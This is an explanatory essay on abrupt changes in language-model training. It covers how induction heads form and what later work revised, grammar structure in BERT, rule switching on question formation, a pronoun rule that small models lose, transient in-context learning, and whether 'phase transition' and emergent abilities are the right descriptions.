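The best-studied sudden improvement in language models is in copying from earlier in a text. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, by Catherine Olsson and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, followed 34 transformers through training and traced this improvement to a small circuit.

### How an induction head copies

A transformer processes text as tokens, and its attention heads move information between token positions. At each position, a head weights every earlier position and takes information mainly from those with the largest weights. Each layer has several heads, and later layers work on the output of earlier ones.

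Suppose a text mentions "Mrs Dursley" and later reaches "Mrs" again. If each word is one token, two heads can predict "Dursley" as follows.

1. At every position, a head in an earlier layer adds a record of the token just before it. The position of "Dursley" now carries the information that "Mrs" came before it.
2. At the second "Mrs", a head in a later layer gives the most weight to positions whose record matches the current token, which leads it to "Dursley".
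3. The later head copies what it finds there, making "Dursley" more probable as the next token.

The later head is the induction head. The procedure works for any pair of tokens. Researchers identify induction heads by giving the model a random sequence twice and checking whether the head helps to repeat it. Like the circuit for modular addition, the induction head handles new combinations of familiar symbols.

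### The evidence from 2022

Olsson and colleagues measured how much lower a model's loss is on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. They called this difference in-context learning, because the extra context lowers the loss. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, the difference rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4, and it stayed there. On a geometric average, the probability the model gave to the correct token went from less than 1.2 times as high at the 500th position as at the 50th to about 1.5 times as high. Induction heads formed in the same window. No change in the training settings was scheduled for that period, so Pinker and Prince's objection to the 1986 simulation does not apply.

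In the opening of a Harry Potter novel, the model was better after the change at completing "the Dursleys" once the name had appeared, but worse at "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. This resembles overregularization, since the model applies a new pattern where it doesn't hold. But unlike a child who already knows "went", the model had not previously learned "Mrs Potter" as an exception.

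All this evidence is about timing. For a causal test, the researchers changed the architecture. A head assigns its weights by comparing the current token with a list of numbers at each earlier position, called a key. They replaced the key k at position j with

s·k(j) + (1 − s)·k(j − 1),

where s is a trainable number between 0 and 1. Each key could now include the preceding token, so the induction head no longer needed help from an earlier layer. Ordinary one-layer models never form induction heads and never show much in-context learning. With the new keys, one-layer models acquired it, and deeper models acquired it sooner. This is good evidence that matching on the preceding token brings about the improvement, although the change could also have helped other mechanisms that use neighbouring tokens.

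The researchers also removed heads from trained models (ablation). In small models built only from attention heads, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. The results were harder to interpret in small models that also had ordinary hidden layers, because removing a head also disturbs the layers that use its output.

Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for their largest models and only about 15 training snapshots of each. They rated the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning in these models as correlational. They also suggested an alternative, that the models learn to combine layers in general at the time induction heads form, which would produce these heads and other useful circuits together.

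### What later work revised

"In-context learning" also means performing a new task after seeing a few examples of it in the prompt. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) tested whether induction heads explain this ability too. It compared them with function-vector heads, whose output represents the task. If the examples in a prompt have wrong answers, adding the function-vector heads' average output from prompts with correct answers usually restores the model's ability to do the task.

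Yin and Steinhardt tested 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Removing function-vector heads clearly lowered accuracy on new tasks. In models with over a billion parameters, removing induction heads that were not also function-vector heads lowered accuracy little more than removing random heads did. On the 2022 measure, the induction heads mattered more in models with over 345 million parameters. The 2022 finding therefore partly holds for the ability measured then, but not for learning a task from examples.

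Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads appeared abruptly in seven Pythia models, at around step 1,000 of 143,000. Function-vector heads appeared at around step 16,000 and strengthened gradually. Many function-vector heads began as induction heads, but the researchers saw none change in the other direction. They suggest that induction heads help models learn the more complex function-vector heads. Their evidence so far is the order of events at eight checkpoints, and they propose testing the idea by removing induction heads during training.

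Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, studied why induction heads form so suddenly. They gave small transformers two labeled images, then a third from one of the same two classes, and the models had to supply its label. The labels changed from one sequence to the next, so memorizing them didn't help. For a while, accuracy stayed at about 50% because the models were choosing between the two labels in the sequence. It then jumped to 99.99%.

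The researchers held parts of the network's activity at set values throughout training to watch the other parts develop separately. They identified three components that each improved smoothly, including one that copies the label to the output. The jump seems to come from their interaction. If an answer requires three independent steps that each work 20% of the time, all three work together 0.8% of the time. This rises to 12.5% when each step works 50% of the time, and to 73% when each works 90% of the time.

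If no component of a circuit is useful without the others, it is unclear why training would build any of them. Nanda and colleagues suggested that an induction head might be slightly useful before the previous-token head it relies on has formed. If an earlier head attends evenly to all the preceding tokens, its output includes a weak signal from the immediately preceding token, which gradient descent can strengthen.

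Singh and colleagues also found that a head can seem unimportant when ablated even though it carries out the computation. Removing their strongest induction head lowered the network's accuracy by only one or two percentage points because other heads compensated, yet that head on its own could reach 98%. This is less of a concern for Yin and Steinhardt's results, since they removed up to 20% of all heads at once.

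Another causal test changes the training text. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) estimated how much each passage contributed to the induction heads in Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters. They then repeated part of the training, either removing the most influential passages (at most a tenth of the data) or adding extra copies of them. The heads formed later when these passages were removed and sooner when they were repeated, while removing or repeating random passages had little effect. Many of the influential passages were repetitive code, LaTeX or database entries.

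The heads eventually reached similar strength either way. They began to form even when the model ignored a random 95% of its training passages. So no small set of examples causes the model to suddenly learn to copy.

In these experiments, in-context learning rose and fell with the heads. Chen, Luo and Pan slightly overstate this result when they present it as direct causal evidence that the heads produce in-context learning. Repetitive text could also strengthen other copying mechanisms, so changing the text does not isolate the heads as ablation does. Changing the training text may still have a lasting practical effect. *What Should Data Teach?* (2026) reports that choosing early training examples for their effect on a circuit gave a model an advantage on held-out text that lasted through 100 billion tokens of ordinary training.

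### A stable ability with changing parts

An ability can stay the same while the attention heads responsible for it change. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) examined ten checkpoints each of Pythia, OLMo and OLMoE models with about a billion active parameters. Induction heads were present by about 6 billion training tokens in Pythia and by 10 to 23 billion in OLMo, depending on how many heads one requires. In OLMoE, they were already present at the first public checkpoint, at about 20 billion tokens.

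In each model, the heads that first passed the test for induction and those that passed it at the end had only about a third of their members in common. OLMoE's two strongest induction heads at the start had almost entirely stopped performing induction by the end. But the circuits contain very few heads, so a low overlap does not necessarily mean that heads were replaced. In OLMo, one head formed first, two more joined it later, and none was lost.

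Xu also removed groups of heads to test whether the former induction heads still mattered. Some had become attention sinks, heads that put most of their weight on the first token regardless of the text, and these no longer contributed to copying. Others had switched to finding earlier copies of the current token, and the model still relied on them.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found a late change in OLMo-2-1B, a model trained on about 4 trillion tokens. One of the circuits studied handles sentences that name two people and require the model to work out which of them receives something. A measure of how much the task depends on this circuit stayed between 50% and 70% from 9 billion tokens until the end of the main training stage, then fell to between 9% and 13% after a short final stage on selected text.

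That circuit included 30% of the model's components, so the damage from removing it should be compared with the damage from removing random components. On a separate task about copying colours, removing a circuit of that size after the final stage lowered accuracy from at least 93% to about 29%, while removing the same number of random components lowered it to between 38% and 63%. Much of the harm therefore came from removing so much of the model.

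### Grammar in models that fill in missing words

Copying is a very simple rule. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) looked for a similar change in how models handle grammar. They trained BERT, a transformer that fills in missing words using the text on both sides. Some attention heads in such models attend mostly to grammatically related words. If "nests" is missing from "builds ugly nests", for example, one head may focus on the verb "builds" and another on the adjective "ugly".

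In all three training runs, these heads formed in a short window, during a steep drop in the loss between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. Accuracy on BLiMP, a large set of minimal pairs covering many points of English grammar, jumped soon afterwards. This order alone does not show that the heads caused the improvement. When the researchers compared different runs, models with more of this internal structure were not better at grammar.

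To test for a causal link, Chen and colleagues added a term to the training loss equal to a constant λ times the attention weight between grammatically related words. A positive λ suppressed this attention pattern, and a negative λ encouraged it. They measured the results after 100,000 steps.

| Grammatical attention during training | Loss on missing words | Accuracy on BLiMP |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% |
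| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps only | 1.75 | 75% |

Suppressing the structure harmed grammatical performance, which supports a causal role. But guessing would score 50%, so the suppressed models kept about 70% of the improvement over chance. Chen and colleagues call the structure "necessary", which is too strong for grammar in general but may be right for the harder constructions. The term added to suppress the structure also stops a head from using related words for any purpose, so part of the damage may have nothing to do with grammar.

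Brief suppression made the grammatical heads appear sooner and more strongly. The small advantage in the last row was no longer significant after longer training. At step 6,000, the suppressed models improved by some other strategy. If suppression continued much beyond that point, the sudden rise in grammatical attention never came, even after the researchers lifted the suppression. Lifting it during that improvement produced the worst models. These experiments show that what a network has already learned can affect whether a later structure forms, even when the training text is the same.

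### From word order to sentence structure

A model can also switch from one rule to another. To turn "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into a question, an English speaker moves "does", the auxiliary of the main clause. A learner who moved the first auxiliary would produce "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" Linguists call the correct rule hierarchical because it depends on how clauses are nested. The two rules give the same answer for simpler sentences, so researchers can train a model only on those and then test which rule it has learned.

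Earlier studies had concluded that ordinary transformers learn the wrong rule. Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers* that those studies had stopped training too soon. They trained ten copies of each model for 300,000 steps. Average accuracy on the revealing questions was under 40% at the point where others had stopped, but later rose to somewhat under 90%. Accuracy on questions like those in training had levelled off long before.

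Murty and colleagues use the word "grokking" in their title but describe this improvement as gradual. However, averaging over ten runs could hide sudden jumps that happened at different times in different runs. The models also did more than memorize at the start, since a model that moves the first auxiliary has already learned a rule, although an incorrect one.

Models of medium depth did best and also scored highest on a measure of how closely a network's computation resembles a tree, the usual diagram of sentence structure. This is a correlation between finished models and does not identify a circuit. Even models that failed on the revealing questions developed internal trees close to the correct ones.

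Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) showed in *Sometimes I am a Tree* that which rule a model learns depends on its training data. They kept the ambiguous questions but added statements that the model only had to copy. When none of these statements had a clause in the middle of another clause, as the unicorn example does, all 50 runs failed to learn the hierarchical rule. When all the statements had one, most runs learned the rule. The models therefore learned how to form questions partly from the statements.

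When the training data mixed the two kinds of statement, runs on identical data could end with opposite results. Every run was perfect on questions like those in training. On the revealing questions, some runs settled near 0% accuracy, others settled near 100%, and the rest kept swinging between high and low accuracy, so an average over all the runs would describe hardly any of them.

The variety of sentence structures also mattered. With fewer than five structures in the copied statements, models memorized how to treat each one. With five to 20 they were unstable, and with at least 50 they reliably adopted a general rule. Qin and colleagues changed the data themselves, so these results are causal evidence about what leads models to adopt a rule. Their explanation that two rules compete inside the network is less certain, because they inferred it from accuracy and did not look for the circuits.

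In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) looked inside such models. They trained 270 small transformers to judge strings of brackets. The training data fit two rules, one requiring the brackets to be properly nested and the other requiring only equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The string ")(" distinguishes the rules because it has one bracket of each kind but is not properly nested.

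Most models followed one rule or the other. Models with attention heads that tracked nesting on familiar strings usually applied the nesting rule to new ones, but removing some of these heads made models follow the rule more often. In another 79 models trained on English questions, a similar attention pattern also predicted the hierarchical rule, and removing the heads made no difference. An internal pattern can therefore reliably predict which rule a model follows without being the mechanism that applies it.

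### Whether "phase transition" is the right term

In physics, a phase transition is an abrupt change in a material's properties, such as melting, that becomes perfectly sharp only in the limit of an infinitely large system. Machine-learning researchers use the term more loosely. Olsson and colleagues compared their result to melting ice only as a possible analogy. Chen and colleagues treat "phase transition", "breakthrough", "break" and "emergence" as synonyms, and locate the event at the step t with the largest value of

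[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)],

where f is the measure being tracked and Δ is a fixed number of steps. This finds where a curve turns upwards most sharply. But even a gentle curve has such a point, so the formula can date a transition without showing that there was one. Chen and colleagues do have other evidence. Their jumps also appear on continuous measures, which rules out the possibility that right-or-wrong scoring created them.

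The choice of horizontal axis can also make a change look sudden. Xu reports a "sharp phase transition" in the formation of attention sinks in OLMo but a "gradual" ramp in OLMoE, which was trained on the same text and uses only some of its weights for each token. The description depends on plotting training on a logarithmic scale.

| Model | Share of heads that were sinks | Rise per billion tokens | Rise per doubling of training |
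|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | 7.4% at 117 billion tokens, 70.3% at 264 billion | 0.43 points | 54 points |
| OLMoE | 3.5% at 20 billion tokens, 42.2% at 104 billion | 0.46 points | 16 points |

The "gradual" change was slightly faster per token. OLMo's heads may have changed abruptly between those two checkpoints, but the checkpoints are 147 billion tokens apart, which is too far to tell.

The term "phase transition" fits induction heads better. The loss, the use of context and the heads all change in the same short window of training, and changing the architecture shifts the timing of the heads and the use of context together. But the window was about the same for models of very different sizes, whereas a phase transition in physics should sharpen as the system grows. Singh and colleagues' results also suggest that smoothly improving parts can produce the jump. "Phase transition" is a fair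 name for a rapid reorganization of the network, but so far it adds no explanation beyond "steep rise". Other tasks may not involve a single event. *Beyond Induction Heads* (2025) reports that circuits form in several phases when a model must work out the task from its examples, but in one phase when it only has to copy.

### What a decoded circuit adds to the old dispute

An induction head is much like the rule for regular verbs in the dual-route account, but for copying, and it works on arbitrary tokens. The network learns this general procedure from training only to predict text, which many critics of the 1986 model would have doubted was possible.

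The circuit contains no explicit symbols, however. It stores the preceding token as a list of numbers, and matches are a matter of degree. In a model with 13 billion parameters, one induction head also helped to sort phrases such as "March fish" and "blue cherry" into categories, putting about 65% of its attention weight on earlier examples of the right category. Pinker and Prince could say that such a network implements a rule, and that the rule explains its behaviour. Their opponents could answer that the rule only approximately describes a graded process. Knowing the circuit narrows this disagreement, because both sides now have to describe the same mechanism, but does not settle whether to call it a rule.

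The formation of induction heads also weakens the assumption that a network must handle everything in one way. Until these heads form, the loss of a small model closely follows that of a one-layer model, which must rely mostly on associations between particular tokens. Afterwards, the same network has both those associations and a general way of copying. Individual rules can also depend on very few parts of a network. When Li and Sreedhar's models kept the pronoun rule, a single head produced most of the preference for "she".

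None of these circuits produces past-tense verbs. A comparable experiment would find the components that make a language model add -ed to unfamiliar verbs, remove them, and check whether the model still prefers "went" to "goed". If it did, the network would have something like two routes. Losing both abilities together would support the single-network account. The experimenters would also have to remove any backup heads, because otherwise the model might still add -ed and the test would be uninformative.

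## Rules that networks learn and then lose

A network can lose a rule it has learned, even when its training data stay the same. The clearest case in language is the pronoun rule that Li and Sreedhar tracked in a model with 11.5 million parameters. About a fifth of the way through training on web text, the model continued "Sue cried because" with "she", but by the end it used "he" instead.

### What the test measures

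The test uses minimal pairs, in which the same opening is followed by either "she" or "he". In conflict items, such as the one about Sue, the name indicates "she", but "he" is more common in the training text overall. In control items, such as "Tom cried because", the name indicates "he", which is also the more common pronoun.

The model still scored 1.00 on the control items after the collapse. Li and Sreedhar conclude that it could still handle the construction and had lost only the rule, which a general preference for "he" had outweighed. They call this displacement. The control score rules out general confusion about pronouns, but a model that put "he" after every name would also score 1.00, so the score is weak evidence about what else survived.

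To see how strongly the model favoured one word, Li and Sreedhar calculated a margin, the average over openings with a girl's name of

log P(she) − log P(he).

The margin is zero when the two words are equally probable, and each additional unit multiplies the probability of "she" relative to "he" by 2.7. In one of the three main web runs, the margin fell below zero and accuracy began to collapse at step 2,800. In another, the margin fell below zero at step 2,900 and accuracy began to collapse at step 3,000. In the third, the margin never rose high enough to meet the study's standard for a usable reading.

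This close timing adds little information. The margin and the held-out accuracy come from the same openings, and an item counts as correct exactly when its margin is above zero, so the two could hardly have changed at very different times. The margin is more useful as a measure of the rule's strength. At their best, the web models made "she" only about three to seven times as probable as "he". Models trained on simple stories kept the rule, and at their best they made "she" roughly a million times as probable or more. Accuracy can be near 100% in both cases, so the web models scored high even though their rule was weak.

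Li and Sreedhar also tested whether a simple classifier could read the name's gender from the model's internal state just before the pronoun. By the end of training, the classifier was right about 96% of the time for the story models and 56% for the web models, compared with 50% for guessing. This suggests that the web models did not keep an intact rule that was merely overridden by a preference for "he" just before the output. However, the classifier had done little better on the web models while they were still following the rule, so it must have missed some of the information they were using.

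### Simple stories and web text

Li and Sreedhar trained models on either simple stories or filtered web pages, with three amounts of distinct text and three random starts for each. The pronoun rule survived in all nine story runs and in none of the nine web runs.

The web results are less clear than that count suggests. Only one web run counted as displaced under the criteria Li and Sreedhar fixed in advance. Two never learned the rule well enough, and six were "unstable", meaning their accuracy was still changing by at least 0.2 near the end. One run finished at 0.77, just under the 0.8 needed to count as survival.

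They attribute the difference to support frequency, which is how often the training text shows the rule being followed. In the stories, "she" was the first pronoun within 16 tokens of a female cue about once every 600 tokens. The same count was zero for girls' names in the web text, because the web models' vocabulary split those names into pieces. A later count with different names found that "she" came first 1.7 times as often as "he" in the web text, compared with 7.9 times for the test names in the stories. "She" was therefore still the better guess after a girl's name in the web text, and a model that switched to "he" was failing to use the evidence the name provided.

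The two collections differ in many other ways, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of support frequency. However, the training settings alone did not cause the collapse, because a model trained on the stories with the web models' settings ended at 0.93. Varying the amount of distinct text changed how far performance on the rule fell, but not whether the model retained the rule.

Other rules did better on the same web text. In the three main runs, accuracy on irregular past tenses, negation and "a" versus "an" ended above 0.8, while accuracy on a related rule for "himself" and "herself" fell. A model small enough to lose the pronoun rule could still finish with high accuracy on irregular past tenses. These final scores do not show whether accuracy on past tenses dipped earlier in training.

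It is also unclear how common such losses are. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* compares early and late checkpoints of one model on 67 types of grammatical contrast. The model preferred the wrong sentences both early and late on 24 types. It moved from wrong to right on nine, including gender agreement in words like "herself", and from right to wrong on none. The comparison averages the first 30% and the last 30% of the checkpoints, so it would miss a rule that the model lost and regained in between.

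### Larger models

The same test gave similar results on public models trained by other groups, so the loss is not peculiar to Li and Sreedhar's own model. The pronoun rule appeared early in every Pythia model tested, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and in a one-billion-parameter OLMo model, but then collapsed in the smallest ones. The drop tended to be larger in smaller Pythia models, with a rank correlation of 0.89 across five sizes, and models with 410 million parameters or more did not collapse. Because only the smallest models collapsed, there are few from which to judge how the depth of the collapse depends on size.

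Larger models can still lose some behaviours during training. In *Emergent Inabilities?*, Michaelov and Bergen (2023) tested eight Pythia models on 12 tasks and found five on which accuracy clearly declined during training, with larger models declining more. In one task, the model must end a famous quotation with a specified wrong word, such as "heavy" after "Absence makes the heart grow". A larger model may have more room for a weak cue like a girl's name, but it also memorizes "fonder" more firmly. Michaelov and Bergen chose tasks on which larger models were already known to do worse, so their results do not show that size usually makes such losses worse.

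### Taking support away

Li and Sreedhar tested whether it matters how often the stories support a rule by editing the stories and training new models on them from scratch. In one experiment, they changed "she" to "he" after girls' names. When they changed every instance, none of the three runs ended with the rule, and the average final margin fell from +3.68 to −2.99. When they changed 44%, which made the two pronouns about equally common after girls' names, the margin stayed slightly positive at +0.27. They discarded the result for 65% because that edit damaged two unrelated rules in two of the three runs.

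The second experiment is cleaner. In the original stories, "an" came before a vowel 485,862 times and "a" did so 20,731 times. Li and Sreedhar changed a growing share of those "an"s to "a" and left everything else unchanged.

| Share of "an" changed to "a" | Remaining "an" for each "a" before a vowel | Final accuracy, average of three runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.4 | 0.96 |
| 50% | 0.92 | 0.67 |
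| 66.7% | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| 75% | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| 90% | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.00 |

Accuracy on pronouns, negation and irregular past tenses stayed within 0.05 of its original level throughout. Only one feature of the text changed, so this is good evidence that the balance of examples determines whether the model ends up following the rule.

Li and Sreedhar describe the edit as destroying the rule, which fits some rows of the table better than others. When two thirds of the examples were changed, models learned the rule and then lost it, as they did with "she". Models trained with all the examples changed never learned the rule, and their score of 0.00 is what a good learner of that text should get. No one took a fully trained model that produced "an apple" and trained it until it lost the rule.

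Wei, Garrette and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers*, had earlier shown that a common form can override a rule in a fully trained model. They trained BERT on Wikipedia and tested whether it matched verbs to their subjects, as in "the section adds". On grammatical nonsense sentences, its error rate was 15.6% when the subject and verb had occurred together in training and 17.6% when they had not, so it had learned something more general than particular pairs. But the error rate was 2.2% when the correct form of the verb was at least 16 times as common as the incorrect form, and 62.5% when the incorrect form was at least 16 times as common.

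Wei and colleagues then retrained BERT, keeping one form of each of 60 verbs at a fixed frequency and varying the other from one occurrence to 10,000. The more common the competing form became, the more often BERT wrongly produced it. A classifier could still identify a verb as singular or plural from BERT's internal state about equally well, whatever the balance between the two forms. BERT seemed to have the information the rule requires but to produce the more common form anyway. This is closer to one pattern overriding another than what Li and Sreedhar found inside their web models.

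### Adding support back

If a shortage of examples caused the loss, extra examples should prevent it. Li and Sreedhar added passages to the web text in which "she" followed girls' names and "he" followed boys' names, and removed an equal amount of neutral text. They compared each amount added with how often supporting examples appeared in the stories, where the rule had survived.

| Added support, relative to the stories | "She" for each "he" after the added girls' names | Average final margin | Runs that recovered |
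|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7 | −0.52 | 0 of 3 |
| 0.01 times | 37 | −0.30 | 0 of 3 |
| 0.1 times | 358 | −0.18 | 0 of 3 |
| Equal | 3,565 | +0.16 | 0 of 3 |
| 3 times | 10,691 | −0.28 | 0 of 3 |

Li and Sreedhar also say the added support reached 450 times the level that sustains the rule. That figure comes from the second column, where 3,565 is about 450 times the stories' ratio of 7.9, but the amount of added text never exceeded three times the density in the stories.

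No run passed the test for recovery, though the added text had some effect. When there was as much added text as story text, final accuracies were 0.17, 0.58 and 0.92, compared with 0.00, 0.17 and 0.17 without it. The run that reached 0.92 failed the control items, apparently because it had begun to favour "she" after boys' names too. On a separate set of sentences with different wording, accuracy in the restoration runs stayed between 0.08 and 0.33.

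Perhaps the examples came at the wrong time, since about a third of them arrived after the usual point of collapse. Li and Sreedhar therefore moved all of them into the first 2,400 steps. One model reached 1.00 while the examples lasted but lost the rule once they stopped, and the other two did no better in the end. Moving all the examples to after step 2,800 did not work either, but the training schedule began shrinking the step size at step 3,080, so a model had little opportunity to relearn anything by then.

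Li and Sreedhar conclude that a rule is easy to destroy and hard to restore, but their two edits are not exact opposites. The removal edit changed the pronouns after the names used in the test. The restoration edit used different names, so that the models could not memorize the answers, and left the web text's existing uses of "he" in place. Most of the added names were also split into several tokens, which may have made them harder for the models to treat as a group. Restoration may therefore have failed because the models did not generalize from the new names to the old ones. A closer match to the removal edit would be to change "he" to "she" after half of the girls' names in the original web text and test the model on the other half.

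A similar asymmetry appears inside the web models, where the choice of names cannot explain it. Li and Sreedhar copied the output of single components between a model at its peak and the same model at the end of training. No single component from the peak restored more than 38% of the lost margin, but one component from the end was enough to reproduce at least half of the collapse. This is expected if the rule needs several parts to work together, since breaking any one of them stops it.

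They recorded their predictions before seeing the relevant results. Of 42 predictions, 22 came true, 12 failed, and eight could not be scored because a control or a measurement had failed. They had expected restoration to work, so the asymmetry they emphasize contradicts one of their predictions. They had also expected the "an" rule to survive when half of its examples were changed, but it fell below their threshold in all three runs.

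The experiments are also limited in size. Li and Sreedhar edited the training text only for the 11.5-million-parameter model, and the main pronoun test has just 12 held-out items, so each item changes the score by about eight percentage points. The separate set of 864 items supports the main pattern, but its sentences are also artificial.

### An ability that fades without a competing answer

In the pronoun case, the rule and the default give different answers. A network can also abandon a general method when its replacement gives the same answers on all the training data.

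In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) gave a transformer eight labeled images of handwritten characters, followed by a ninth to label. Three of the eight showed the same character as the ninth, so the model could copy the label from them. Each character also kept the same label throughout training, so the model could memorize it instead. To find out which method the model used, they tested it on sequences in which the characters had new, randomly chosen labels, so that only copying would work.

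Accuracy on the new labels rose well above the 50% expected from guessing and then fell back, while the training loss kept falling. An earlier study with the same settings had stopped after 500,000 steps, before the decline began, but Singh and colleagues continued for up to 50 million. Making the model wider slowed the decline, though making it deeper did not preserve copying. Using more characters also slowed the decline, probably because each one then appeared less often and was harder to memorize.

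A penalty on large weights seemed to completely prevent the model from losing its ability to copy, as long as the penalty was not too strong. This suggests that copying needs smaller weights than memorizing, just as the general solution does in Varma and colleagues' theory of grokking. Singh and colleagues describe the fading of copying as the opposite of grokking, because the model moves from a more general method to a less general one.

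*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) examines the strategy that replaces in-context learning in a two-layer model. In this hybrid strategy, the model memorizes which label belongs to each character, looks for that label in the sequence, and copies it regardless of the image beside it. Both strategies use the same induction heads in the second layer, but they require the first layer to do different things.

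The two methods therefore help each other as well as compete. The model learned very slowly on training data that only copying could solve, but much faster when the researchers gave it the second layer of a model that had ended up with the hybrid method. But once a model had fully developed the hybrid method, copying did not appear, even on data that would normally encourage it.

Singh and colleagues summarize this in a small mathematical model, whose loss has the form

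(E₁ + μ) × E₂ + α × C.

E₁ is the error of the copying method, which the network learns quickly, and E₂ is the error of the slower hybrid. C is large when both methods are active, so the term α × C makes them compete. Either method can reduce the loss, but when μ is above zero, only the hybrid can bring it to zero. The network therefore copies first and later switches to the hybrid. If μ is zero, copying works just as well in the long run, so the network keeps using it.

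The mathematical model suggested a way to preserve copying by changing the training data. The network normally has to match two different drawings of the same character, which makes copying slightly unreliable. When the researchers put an exact duplicate of the image to be labelled among the labelled ones, copying persisted in both the small network and a 12-layer one.

*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) gives a simpler explanation for this kind of fading. It proposes that the general solution is close to a partly learned version of the memorizing one, so a network passes near the general solution while learning to fit its training data more exactly, then loses the general ability because it keeps learning.

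Very long training can also undo grokking. Prakash (2026) reports in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* that networks trained on handwritten digits and modular addition eventually fell back to chance on held-out examples, while training accuracy stayed perfect. *Grokking and Generalization Collapse* (2025) describes such a collapse in training runs of up to ten million steps, without weight decay. The dataset stayed the same, unlike in Varma and colleagues' experiments, where generalization disappeared after they shrank the dataset.

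### What would allow a recovery

When a child says "goed", a broad pattern also overrides a more specific response. The child's broad pattern is the rule, and the specific response is a memorized word. In the web models, the broad pattern is just a preference for a common pronoun, and the specific response is the rule, because it depends on the name. The child also recovers, but Li and Sreedhar's models had not recovered when training ended.

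Some of that difference may come from how long the models trained. Most of the web runs were still changing when they stopped, so the rule might have recovered later. The small Pythia models are stronger evidence that the decline can last, since they trained on about 300 billion tokens and still ended with the rule weakened or lost.

Language models can recover lost accuracy. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) tracked a task that requires a model to repeat a sentence without correcting its mistakes. In most of the models, accuracy fell and then recovered during training, and in the largest it later rose and fell again. The early success may mean little, since a model that has not yet learned the usual wording would not tend to replace mistakes with it. Sabatelli's network may also have succeeded early without learning the rule, because of where its outputs started.

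A child's memory for "went" has two advantages over the pronoun rule. Children hear the word constantly, so they soon hear the correct form again after each lapse. Remembering "went" also gives the right answer every time, while the regular pattern never does for that verb, so memory is the better method in the long run. In Singh and colleagues' mathematical model, the method with the long-run advantage dips slightly as the faster method forms, then recovers and wins. Their transformer's loss showed the same dip. This is a closer parallel to the child than the pronoun rule is, although the dip was slight and Singh and colleagues do not fully understand its cause.

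Recovery probably also depends on how much of the lost ability remains in the network. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (Luo, Lee et al., 2026) describes a transformer trained first on an artificial grammar and then on sentences that used only half of the grammar's rules. The model soon stopped using the missing rules in the text it produced, but it could still interpret them in other text for far longer.

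They explain the gap by how the weights move. If every training step pushes a weight in the same direction by η, the weight moves ηt in t steps. If the pushes are random, they mostly cancel out, and the weight typically moves only η√t. The time needed to cover a given distance is then proportional to 1/η in the first case and to 1/η² in the second. With steps a third as large, a steady push should take three times as long to have the same effect, and random drift nine times as long. In their experiments, the loss of the behaviour followed the first pattern and the loss of the internal information followed the second.

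Luo and colleagues found a similar gap in a model trained on English and French and then on English alone. After the switch, the model almost stopped producing French in fewer than 100 steps, but its internal representation of French deteriorated only later. The model recovered French immediately if they put it back into the training text before that deterioration, but relearned it much less well if they waited until afterwards. Because they caused the loss by changing the training data, their experiment explains the chances of recovery better than it explains a dip that occurs without such a change.

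Li and Sreedhar's web models may have been past the stage when the rule is easy to recover, since by the end their internal states showed little sign of the name's gender. One could test this by saving a web model at several points after the collapse and training each copy, with the same step size, on text that supports the rule for the original names. If Luo and colleagues' account applies, the earliest copies should recover within a few steps and the later ones much more slowly.

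## Attempts to predict when behaviour will change

A forecast can address whether a network's behaviour will change, when, or what the new behaviour will be. Researchers who get one of these right often can't say much about the others. For example, Li and Sreedhar correctly predicted from support frequency which text would preserve the pronoun rule, but they did not predict how much support a rule needs to survive. Yang's Tolerance Principle sets an exact limit on exceptions, but to predict when the change will happen, a forecaster would also have to know how fast a child's vocabulary will grow.

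It also matters whether someone made the prediction before seeing the result. Nanda and colleagues' progress measures change thousands of steps before a network groks, but the researchers derived them from the finished network. Anyone who looks back over enough curves will find one that moved early. Jeffares and van der Schaar recommend that machine-learning researchers adopt preregistration, which means recording a prediction before collecting the data that will test it.

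### Jumps that come from the scoring

Suppose a model must produce a 20-token answer, and an error in any token makes the answer wrong. If it gets each token right with probability 0.90, and errors are independent, the whole answer is right about 12% of the time (0.90^20).

| Tokens right | Whole answers right |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 98% | 67% |
| 99% | 82% |

The model improves steadily in the left column, but a researcher who plotted only the right column would see an ability that is missing at first and then appears suddenly.

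Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many reported jumps in ability come from how answers are scored, for example by giving credit only for an exact match. They compared smaller and larger models, but the same mathematics applies to successive checkpoints of one model. When they rescored GPT-3 models' arithmetic by how many tokens were wrong, performance improved gradually with model size. With more test problems, they also found that some smaller models that had appeared to score zero were doing better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, more than 92% of the claimed jumps appeared under two scoring methods, one of which requires an exact match. They also made image-processing networks appear to jump by choosing a harsh enough score.

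One reply is that the all-or-nothing score may be the one that matters. A program with one wrong token may not run, so its user does see a jump in performance. Some jumps also appear on continuous measures, as they did with induction heads and with Chen and colleagues' models of grammar.

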